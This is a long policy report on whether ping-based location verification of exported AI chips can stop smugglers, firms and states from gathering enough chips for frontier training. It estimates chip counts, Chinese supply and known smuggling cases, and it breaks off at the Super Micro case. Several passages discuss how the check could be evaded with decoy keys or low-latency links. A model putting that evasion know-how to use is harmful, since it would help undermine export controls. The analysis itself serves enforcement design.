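# Which smugglers, companies and states AI chip location verification must defeat to constrain frontier training

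## What does location verification check, and whom does it have to catch?

Location verification is any method a regulator or chip maker uses to check where an exported AI chip is. It is meant to find diverted chips, which are chips moved to a place or user that export rules forbid. Smuggling is covert diversion. Interest in these checks comes mainly from the United States, whose companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad and whose government has restricted exports of the most advanced ones since 2022.

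The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the main ones. Sellers need a license to ship advanced AI chips to three groups of countries, one of which includes China. They now also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, added because of the risk of diversion. Most buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries. The controls still apply when a chip is later resold abroad.

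The export rules also cover a kind of diversion in which no chip leaves its declared location. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides substantial computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever the data center is. BIS (2026) presented this requirement as a way to stop companies from getting around the shipping restrictions by renting computers in third countries. A location check cannot detect this kind of diversion, because the chip is where it is supposed to be. The discussion below covers diversion in which the hardware itself ends up in the wrong country.

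Such hardware is hard to track because it passes through many companies. American law enforcement has few chances to see the chips leave because the factories that make them are outside the United States, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The designer, usually Nvidia, may sell to a server maker such as Dell or Super Micro, whose servers then go through a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that there are only a few large distributors but many small resellers scattered around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they knew of the plan. Foreign resellers are liable under US law, but investigators usually need a foreign government's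 help to get their records.

### How a ping bounds a distance

GPS is an unreliable way to locate AI chips because its signals often fail to reach the inside of a data center and can be forged. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that researchers have built equipment for about $200 that forges them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compared inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, and found only physical inspection and ping-based location verification fit for enforcement. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, pings always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspection did.

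Ping-based verification bounds a chip's distance from a trusted computer by timing a signed reply. It goes like this:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a request containing a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs that number with its identity key, a secret number that the manufacturer stored in that one chip, and returns the result.
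3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number was fresh, a recording of an earlier reply is useless.
4. The server repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time, since congestion on the network can only lengthen a trip. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 repetitions.
5. The server turns the time into a distance.

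The last step converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so in a 10 ms round trip the signal covers at most 2,000 km, and the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. This limit holds even if the reply took a different route from the request, because neither route can be shorter than the straight line. Each additional server gives another circle, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

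IAPS used real internet measurements to work through two example cases. In the first, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The one-way time is 4.665 ms, which puts the chip within 933 km of the server and makes China implausible. In the second, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the bound grows to 4,848 km, so the measurement no longer rules out China. Shanghai is less than 1,400 km from Osaka, but the bound is more than three times that distance because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues.

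That error can only overstate the chip's distance, which is what makes the method secure. A buyer in Shanghai who wants to pass for a customer in Tokyo needs a shorter time, and most tricks lengthen it. A relay in Tokyo must still forward the request to Shanghai and wait for the chip's signature, so the measured time includes the whole journey. Deliberate delay widens the circle further, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a circle covering half the globe is itself suspicious.

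A private fiber line avoids detours, so it could fool a server calibrated to the usual slowness of internet traffic. But it cannot beat the limit of 200 km per millisecond, at which even a perfectly straight fiber from Shanghai to Osaka would need nearly 7 ms each way. Radio and laser links are harder to guard against because signals in air or space travel at close to 300 km per millisecond. The operator could use that figure instead, which would cover every physically possible link. However, the compliant chip in Tokyo would then have a bound of about 1,400 km, which includes parts of China, and IAPS thinks compliant chips might fail such a test more than half the time.

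The timing of a reply shows how far away the key is, which is the chip's distance only if the key is still inside the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes how a decoy that can produce valid replies could stay at the approved address while the real chip goes elsewhere. The decoy's replies would arrive with the right timing. The scheme therefore depends on the key staying in the chip, and how hard the key is to extract depends a good deal on who is trying.

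Location verification is close to use. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100 chip and that Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

### What the check can report

The best outcome is a confirmed location, which means that the circle, or the overlap of several circles, excludes every forbidden country. This is easier in Western Europe or South America, where a server has thousands of kilometers to spare. Gdansk, in Poland, is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a server there would need its answer within 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad. IAPS guesses that a few dozen servers would cover the world, with most of the effort going into places like Gdansk.

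If the chip answers correctly but too slowly, its permitted location remains unconfirmed, but the delay is weak evidence that the chip has moved. In the measurements that IAPS used, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away. By the arithmetic above, 356 ms gives a bound of 35,600 km, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the result would not narrow down the chip's location at all. A sensible operator would therefore want to see slow answers over hours or days, in tests from more than one server, before sending anyone to investigate.

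The remaining outcome is that a chip does not respond, which can have many innocent causes, such as a firewall, a broken server or storage in a warehouse before resale. A new chip cannot respond until it is installed and connected to a network, so, as Avellar and Grunewald note, the method cannot locate it during shipping and storage, when much diversion could take place. Chips in working data centers, however, seldom stop responding permanently. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center whose operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If a tenth of a customer's chips stopped responding in one month, breakdowns would be a poor explanation.

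In all three cases the check only reports a result, and a chip that fails keeps running. To stop the chip, its maker would have to add another mechanism, such as a lock tied to location or an operating license that must be renewed for the chip to keep working. These are separate proposals with their own engineering and opponents. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a congressional bill to mandate location verification, included language saying that it does not require a kill switch (quoted in the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*). A diverted chip can therefore still be used in a training run after it fails its check, and what happens next depends on investigators.

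### Four kinds of diverter

The people who might want to evade the check differ greatly in their capabilities, so we can sort them into four tiers.

| Tier | Money | Skill | Access to the hardware | Exposure to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small traders | A few servers' worth at a time | Buying, shipping, paperwork | Brief, between purchase and sale | High within reach of US or allied police, slight elsewhere |
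| Organized networks | Large sums, partly customers' money | Shell companies, false documents, some hired technicians | Whole consignments, until delivery | High, since they need firms and bank accounts in cooperative countries |
| Well-funded private buyers | Around $1 billion | Can hire hardware specialists | Their own data center, for as long as the chips last | Depends on where they and their business are |
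| States | No practical limit | Own laboratories and intelligence services | Any chip on their territory | Almost none for officials; the state may lose future supply |

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that stop working without a valid license. The design is mainly meant to resist a clandestine private project of about a billion dollars with serious hardware expertise, and its more ambitious goal is to resist a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses three tiers of adversary: commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and states. Both papers rank adversaries by their ability to attack a chip. Such a ranking gives little weight to traders who buy servers and resell them without opening them, though these traders may matter a lot to the supply of diverted chips.

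The tiers differ in what an adversary does with the chips, not only in how much money it has. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, maps several active routes into China, including purchases by universities, transshipment through Southeast Asia, and a chip importer that it puts at $4.6 billion. An importer of that size has more money than the private project in *Embedded Off-Switches*. But a smuggling network wants to pass the chips on. It has been paid once the servers arrive, so a failed ping a month later hurts it only if investigators trace the servers back to it. A private buyer has to run the chips for months or years and face the check throughout. The two also do business with each other, so whoever moved a chip is often not the one holding it when a landmark server sends a request.

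*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an older Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, describes three settings in which a chip's security features might have to work. "Adversary" here has its computer-security meaning of anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, which can include an ordinary company. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery; American technology companies are the standard example. In a *covertly adversarial* setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught, as an international shell company would. In an *openly adversarial* setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. IAPS, which adopts this scheme, puts rogue states in this last setting and says that only provably secure hardware or software would be enough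 against them.

Unlike a ranking by resources, the CNAS settings account for whether an adversary has much to lose from being caught, and they do not line up neatly with the four tiers. No CNAS setting fits a small trader who spends little and has little to fear because their country never extradites anyone. A state can belong in either of the upper two settings. If it hopes to buy more chips through intermediaries next year, it has good reason to hide what it did with this year's, so it will act covertly despite its resources. A state that already has all the chips it expects to get can ignore the landmark servers.

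### What counts as defeating a diverter

"Defeating" smugglers can mean at least three things. A check might prevent diverted chips from arriving or running, detect that chips have been diverted, or make diversion more expensive, so that fewer people attempt it and those who do get fewer chips for their money.

Hardly anyone who works on location verification promises that it will prevent smuggling. Feldgoise told Tavenner that stopping all smuggling would be impossible and that the aim is to detect and disrupt large rings. CSET expects the method to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that it has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Ansari's standard for commercial and other non-state actors is that getting around the mechanism should cost more than complying with it, while for states it is that tampering should leave evidence an inspector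 can find later. Engineers call hardware that preserves such evidence tamper-evident, and hardware meant to keep intruders out tamper-resistant.

Ansari's standard for states seems technically realistic, but detection is only as useful as the response to it. BIS can fine a foreign reseller, and prosecutors can indict its owner and seek extradition. Against a government that already has the chips in a guarded building, the main remaining threat is to cut off the next shipment, and by then the government may have enough chips.

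Cost, however, favors a software-only system. IAPS estimated in 2024 that one would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while Avellar and Grunewald give $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the server network. Both sums are trivial compared with the value of the chips. Protecting the key from someone who can take the chip apart would take much more work. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden the hardware, and this would not protect chips already sold.

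Whoever builds the system therefore has to choose a design target, the strongest diverter it is meant to withstand. A modest target might be fine for export enforcement in general, since breaking up any smuggling ring is a gain. But a limit on frontier training runs, the ones that use about as much computation as the largest of their time, fails if even one diverter collects enough chips for such a run and keeps them working, however many smaller operators the check has caught. The target for limiting these runs depends on which of the four tiers can do that.

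## How many diverted chips would a frontier training run need?

A training run is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the number of chips it needs depends on how fast each chip works and how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds)

An operation is one addition or multiplication. The formula includes the share of peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A reasonable estimate for a large, well-run cluster is 40%.

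Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% of that speed, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Completing a run of 10^26 operations in that time therefore takes about 29,000 H100s, and a run of 5 × 10^26 takes about 145,000.

The table repeats the calculation for two of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, and for Huawei's Ascend 910C. Their speeds come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The last column is a rough figure, explained below, for the largest run a developer could do in late 2026.

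| Chip | Peak speed (10^15 per second) | Chips for 10^26 | Chips for 5 × 10^26 | Chips for 4 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 29,000 | 145,000 | 1,160,000 |
| B200 | 2.25 | 12,900 | 64,000 | 514,000 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 11,600 | 58,000 | 463,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.75 | 38,500 | 192,000 | 1,540,000 |

These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. A developer who trains for 200 days needs half as many chips, and one whose chips reach only 30% of peak speed needs a third more. Training on 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles about twice as fast, could nearly halve the number of chips needed where it works.

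Diverted chips come in several models, so it helps to count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where 1 H100e is the computing power of one H100. Based on the speeds above, a B200 is 2.25 H100e.

### How large are the largest runs?

A run of 10^26 operations is no longer especially large. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts to apply to a developer at that size, and xAI probably used about five times as many operations for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025.

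Leading developers rarely publish these figures, so outsiders have to estimate the largest runs of late 2026 from the hardware. The largest AI data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If its computing equipment can draw about 950 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the servers and networking, needs a little under 2 kilowatts, the site can power about half a million B300s. Running all of them for 100 days would perform slightly more than 4 × 10^27 operations. Developers probably don't give a whole site of that size to one run for so long, but they can join several sites together, so this is a plausible top of the range rather than a hard limit.

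A training run of Grok 4's size still takes "tens of thousands" of Blackwell chips, the figure that policy discussions often assume for a frontier run. As a general description, that figure was already too low in mid-2025, when Blablová and Rahman put frontier training at hundreds of thousands of chips. The largest run that late-2026 hardware allows would take around half a million of the newest chips, or more than a million H100e.

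### Could a developer get by with fewer?

The best-known evidence for a small number is DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report says that the company trained it on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for China and could sell it there until October 2023. The run lasted just under two months and took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the chips averaged about a third of their peak speed. V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B in most of DeepSeek's tests, although Meta had used more than ten times as many operations to train Llama.

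Chinese developers have since used much more hardware. Tencent's contract with the Japanese provider Datasection covers 15,000 B200s near Osaka and is worth over $1.2 billion across three years, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-center company Introl. That cluster has about 16 times the computing power of the one that trained V3. Chinese labs in general now use Blackwell chips, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

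DeepSeek's V3 is good evidence that better methods can reach a given level of ability with far less computation. But this does not make frontier runs smaller, because the leading developers can adopt the same methods, which DeepSeek published, and still use all the computing power they have. An export control meant to stop a rival from matching last year's models will not hold for long, because the number of chips needed to match them falls every year. If the aim is instead to keep a rival out of the largest runs, the number of chips the rival needs has been rising.

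Distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, has a similar effect. It lets a developer catch up cheaply by paying for access to someone else's model, and a location check cannot prevent it. But it works only once the stronger model exists, so it reduces the value of limiting frontier runs without reducing the number of chips such a run needs.

The chips in a training run can be spread across several sites. Normally they must all share their results after each step, which takes very fast links. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes and continue from the result.

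Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes up two bytes. Each exchange of results between sites then transfers 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the chips sit idle more than 90% of the time when the sites exchange results after every step, but about 3% of the time when they do so every 500 steps.

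Most public tests of such methods have used models far smaller than frontier models, and the averaging may reduce the model's quality somewhat, so a developer would probably need slightly more chips in total. But a run that takes 145,000 H100e could be split across ten sites with 14,500 each. Someone collecting diverted chips could therefore deliver them to several modest data centers, as long as one developer controlled all the sites.

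### What else does a developer need chips for?

A developer runs many smaller experiments before the final training run. The often-quoted cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek's V3 left these out, as DeepSeek acknowledged in its report. If a developer devotes a fifth of its chips to the final run, and that run takes 145,000 H100e, it needs 725,000 in total.

Reinforcement learning adds to this. In this stage the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Much of the work is generating attempts, which takes many chips but less communication between them, so a developer can do it on weaker chips or at scattered sites.

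Serving users takes even more chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's chips from every source and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. In a companion article, ChinaTalk reached the same figure by counting how much computing power China's AI work needs. A 5 × 10^26 run would occupy about 5% of that supply for 100 days.

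Diverted chips also come without a warranty. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them, so a careful buyer would want spares.

The smaller number is the right one for limiting training runs, though. A determined developer can postpone experiments for a few months or move its users to other chips, so it only has to keep enough good chips together for the run itself. Export controls that leave it short of chips for everything else would hurt its business but might not stop the run.

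### What can a Chinese developer get legally?

ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 460,000 H100e of Nvidia chips imported when their sale there was still legal. These include 116,000 H800s, which together could do 4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Nearly half of the total is H20s, a later chip for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power. ChinaTalk considers the H20 very good at serving users.

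The H200 is now the main legal import. It has more memory than the H100 and about the same arithmetic speed, so one H200 counts as one H100e here. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow its sale to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the rule that followed in January replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, with conditions including outside testing in the United States and proof of sufficient supply for American buyers. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

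Most of these chips have not reached the Chinese mainland, mainly because the Chinese government has held them back. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland under the new licenses.

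How much these chips matter depends on which figure one uses. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could do about 2 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, and the 40,000 on the mainland about 1.4 × 10^26. But a company with only 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to complete one training run of 10^26 operations.

The chips may be usable in Hong Kong. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States has cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 chips each and that Chinese regulators allow them to install the chips there. However, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the city cannot power the chips.

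American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so moving a licensed H200 from Hong Kong to the mainland mostly defies the Chinese government rather than the American one. Verifying that such a chip was still in Hong Kong would do little to limit training, because the Chinese government could let the whole stock into the mainland whenever it wanted.

Chinese-made chips are the other legal source of computing power in China. ChinaTalk puts their total at 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million, and Huawei made more than three quarters of that. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. Together, those 2026 chips could do between 5 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at the usual 40% utilization.

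The 40% figure is doubtful for Huawei chips. In DeepSeek's tests, the Ascend 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman also describe frequent software crashes, many defects, and a supply divided among dozens of developers. The training runs Huawei had disclosed as of mid-2025 used only several thousand chips each.

Larger Huawei clusters now exist. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has about 1.25 million H100e, as the estimate above implies, Horinger has nearly 90,000. Even at half the usual efficiency, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over two months. So China probably needs no diverted chips for a run of that size, if the software works reliably across so many chips.

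Larger training runs would need more computing power, and Huawei may fall further behind Nvidia in producing it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

### Does renting abroad replace diverted chips?

Until November 2026, the easiest substitute for diverted chips was to rent chips. American rules already required a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even at a site outside China, as BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance that May. But a Chinese company could generally rent such chips from an owner based elsewhere.

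ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about a million H100 equivalents abroad in this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and calls this its most uncertain figure. By itself, Tencent's cluster near Osaka could perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this computing power for large training runs, citing latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong for a run at a single site, because the heavy traffic is between chips at that site and an engineer in Beijing can start and monitor the run remotely. A reader who commented on the article thought that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. It is also an obstacle that the million H100e is spread over many sites, most of which are probably too small for a frontier run.

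The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to this kind of access when a data center provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

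In 100 days, that many H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3's training took. A training run of 10^26 operations would need 38 such sites to finish in the same time.

A developer might try to combine 38 small sites using the distributed methods described above. The rule addresses this by adding together data centers that are networked to share resources and balance workloads. It is unclear whether that definition would cover a customer who rented from unrelated operators and connected the sites itself.

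The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for other customers cannot simply switch to serving Chinese customers. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on how many licenses BIS grants.

Companies have already reacted to the rule. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, according to press reports collected in SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, and thinks Chinese labs may move training to China while running finished models overseas, according to a summary of its findings in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*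 (2026).

If SemiAnalysis is right about that shift, the rule will increase the demand for smuggled chips. Limits on renting would be less effective if developers could easily get diverted chips instead, and location verification would do little while developers could rent chips freely.

Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. Even a modest share of the American cloud could add more than 60% to China's computing power, according to King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but it is not law.

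### How many chips are left to divert?

Location verification can look pointless because developers have so many other sources of computing power. ChinaTalk's central estimates for older legal imports, Chinese-made chips and rented computers add up to 2.4 million H100e, about 16 times what a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations needs. A check that caught every smuggler would leave these sources in place, and developers could switch to them. The Hong Kong stock of H200s strengthens the objection, because it alone could support four such runs at once.

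This objection is basically correct for runs of around 10^26 operations. It is less convincing for larger runs, because no single developer can use the whole national total. The table below shows how many H100e one developer would still have to divert in various situations, assuming a 100-day run and chips that work together without loss. Mixing Nvidia and Huawei chips in one run would waste some of them, so the true numbers are probably higher where both appear.

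| What the developer has legally | Still needed for 10^26 | Still needed for 5 × 10^26 | Still needed for 4 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29,000 | 145,000 | 1,160,000 |
| 10,000 licensed H200s | 19,000 | 135,000 | 1,150,000 |
| 100,000 licensed H200s | 0 | 45,000 | 1,060,000 |
| 15,000 rented B200s | 0 | 111,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 760 rented H100s, the new threshold | 28,000 | 144,000 | 1,160,000 |
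| A Huawei site like Horinger, at half efficiency | 0 | 101,000 | 1,110,000 |
| 100,000 H200s, 15,000 rented B200s and the Huawei site | 0 | 0 | 980,000 |

For a training run of Grok 4's size, a developer would need to divert between zero and 145,000 H100e, depending on how much compute it can get legally. A company with 10,000 H200s and no large rented cluster would still need 135,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, so this company would need less than half of even the low estimate.

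For a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations, legal sources would hardly reduce the number of diverted chips one developer needs. Even the Chinese government would struggle to find enough chips at home. The older imports and Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count come to about 1.36 million H100e, and the training run would occupy 85% of them for 100 days. Many of those chips are old or slow, and companies are using them for other things.

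Prices also suggest that legal chips are a poor substitute for diverted ones. One person told Reuters that by late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. If the Blackwell server also has eight chips, its price per unit of computing power is roughly 35% to 50% higher than the H200 server's. Buyers with easy access to good legal chips would not pay so much. But these are asking prices from a single source, and Beijing's own restrictions on H200 imports must explain part of the rise.

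Legal chips can also make diverted ones more useful. Tencent and ByteDance have said they plan to use Huawei chips to serve users and keep their Nvidia chips for training. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that the export rules allow. If cards like these can serve a company's users, the company can reserve its better chips, including any smuggled ones, for a training run. It then needs fewer diverted chips, but each one contributes more to the run.

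The sources of chips also differ in who can cut off access to them. Patel and colleagues, who think the United States should let Chinese labs rent chips abroad, argue that it can monitor rented chips and cut off access almost instantly. A lab that rents therefore has reason to want some chips that the United States cannot switch off, even while renting is cheaper. Smuggled chips and Huawei's chips meet that need, and chips that Nvidia has already delivered under license may too.

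Decisions in Washington and Beijing can therefore change the number of diverted chips a company needs faster than smugglers can. A company that has 10,000 H200s and rents a cluster like Tencent's needs to divert about 101,000 H100e for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run. If BIS refuses its provider a license in February 2027, the number rises to nearly 135,000. If Beijing then lets the company import the other 90,000 H200s that Washington allows, the number falls to about 45,000.

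## Who has diverted chips so far, and do small shipments add up?

Smugglers have probably brought more than enough chips into China for a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, although nobody has shown that any one developer holds enough for one. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through the end of 2025. That is more than four times what a 100-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations needs, and a little over half of what the largest run of late 2026 would need. How much these chips matter for frontier training depends heavily on who moved them and whether one buyer could get a large share.

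### How Epoch AI arrived at 660,000

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain outside China and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI made two estimates of the total, one based on each step.

For the outside end, Epoch AI collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 that together describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100e. It lowered this total because some of the allegations may be wrong and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raised the total by much more, because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. It assumed that the public cases cover about 25% of all smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. That share is higher than the detection rate for some other illicit trades. Epoch AI drew on research about tax evasion and corporate fraud rather than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat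 offender can often trace earlier shipments too.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed detection rate. The two largest cases involve the server maker Super Micro and a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed. If three quarters of the Super Micro chips and half of the chips missing at Megaspeed reached China, the total, including the smaller cases, is about 190,000 H100e. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 600,000, not far from Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method. A detection rate of 80% would give 190,000, and a rate of 10% would give 1.5 million.

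The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each generally selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 vendors selling 2,000 chips each would sell 150,000 a year. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which it guessed account for about 18% of the total. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

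Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the range because a high draw from one is often averaged with a low draw from the other. But both methods use some of the same news reports, so they could be wrong in the same direction, and the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published 90% interval.

Two other groups have published estimates. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) covers only 2024, and ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025.

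| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e, from CNAS | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The estimates overlap a lot, but the overlap is weaker evidence that they are right because they share a source. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on the same work. The estimates also change a lot with each new case. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Super Micro charges became public, and that single indictment raised it by 30%.

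### How large are the known cases?

Epoch AI lists twelve cases of chip diversion. The tiers in the table below are a judgment based on each case's size and what investigators or reporters have alleged about it.

| Size | Alleged diverters | Chips | H100e | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | A college student (6), a Shenzhen merchant (60), the Janford Realtor case (400) | 466 | About 150 | Small traders |
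| 1,000 to 10,000 chips | ALX Solutions (1,600), Hao Global (1,776), Leslie Zhou (2,000), "William" (2,400), "Mike" (4,800), Li Ming (5,600), Aperia (10,000) | About 28,000 | About 28,000 | Brokers and organized networks |
| Over 10,000 chips | Megaspeed (50,000), Super Micro (80,000) | 130,000 | 252,000 | Organized networks |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 83% of the chips, and nearly 90% of the computing power because so many of their chips were Blackwells. The middle group may be more concentrated than it looks, because the Li Ming and Aperia entries are probably two parts of one case. Epoch AI values them at $140 million and $250 million, which add up to $390 million, and CNAS reports that Singapore arrested three people over servers worth that amount.

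None of the twelve is a government, and none is clearly a developer collecting chips for its own training run. Megaspeed comes closest to a private buyer because it ran its own data centers, but its business was renting out computers.

Large schemes may be easier to find than small ones, so the known cases could understate how much small traders matter. Large schemes involve more people, more bank transfers and orders large enough to concern compliance staff. Suppose investigators have found half of the chips that large schemes moved, but only a tenth of those that smaller diverters moved. The actual numbers would then be about 260,000 chips from large schemes and 270,000 from smaller ones, a roughly even split. These detection rates are hypothetical, but the resulting total of 530,000 chips is not far from Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000, so the evidence doesn't rule them out.

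Newer cases have mostly added to the middle group. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, who owns a California technology company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). That would be nearly 10,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's Super Micro figures. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server.

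### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send Super Micro's servers to China. They were Wally Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

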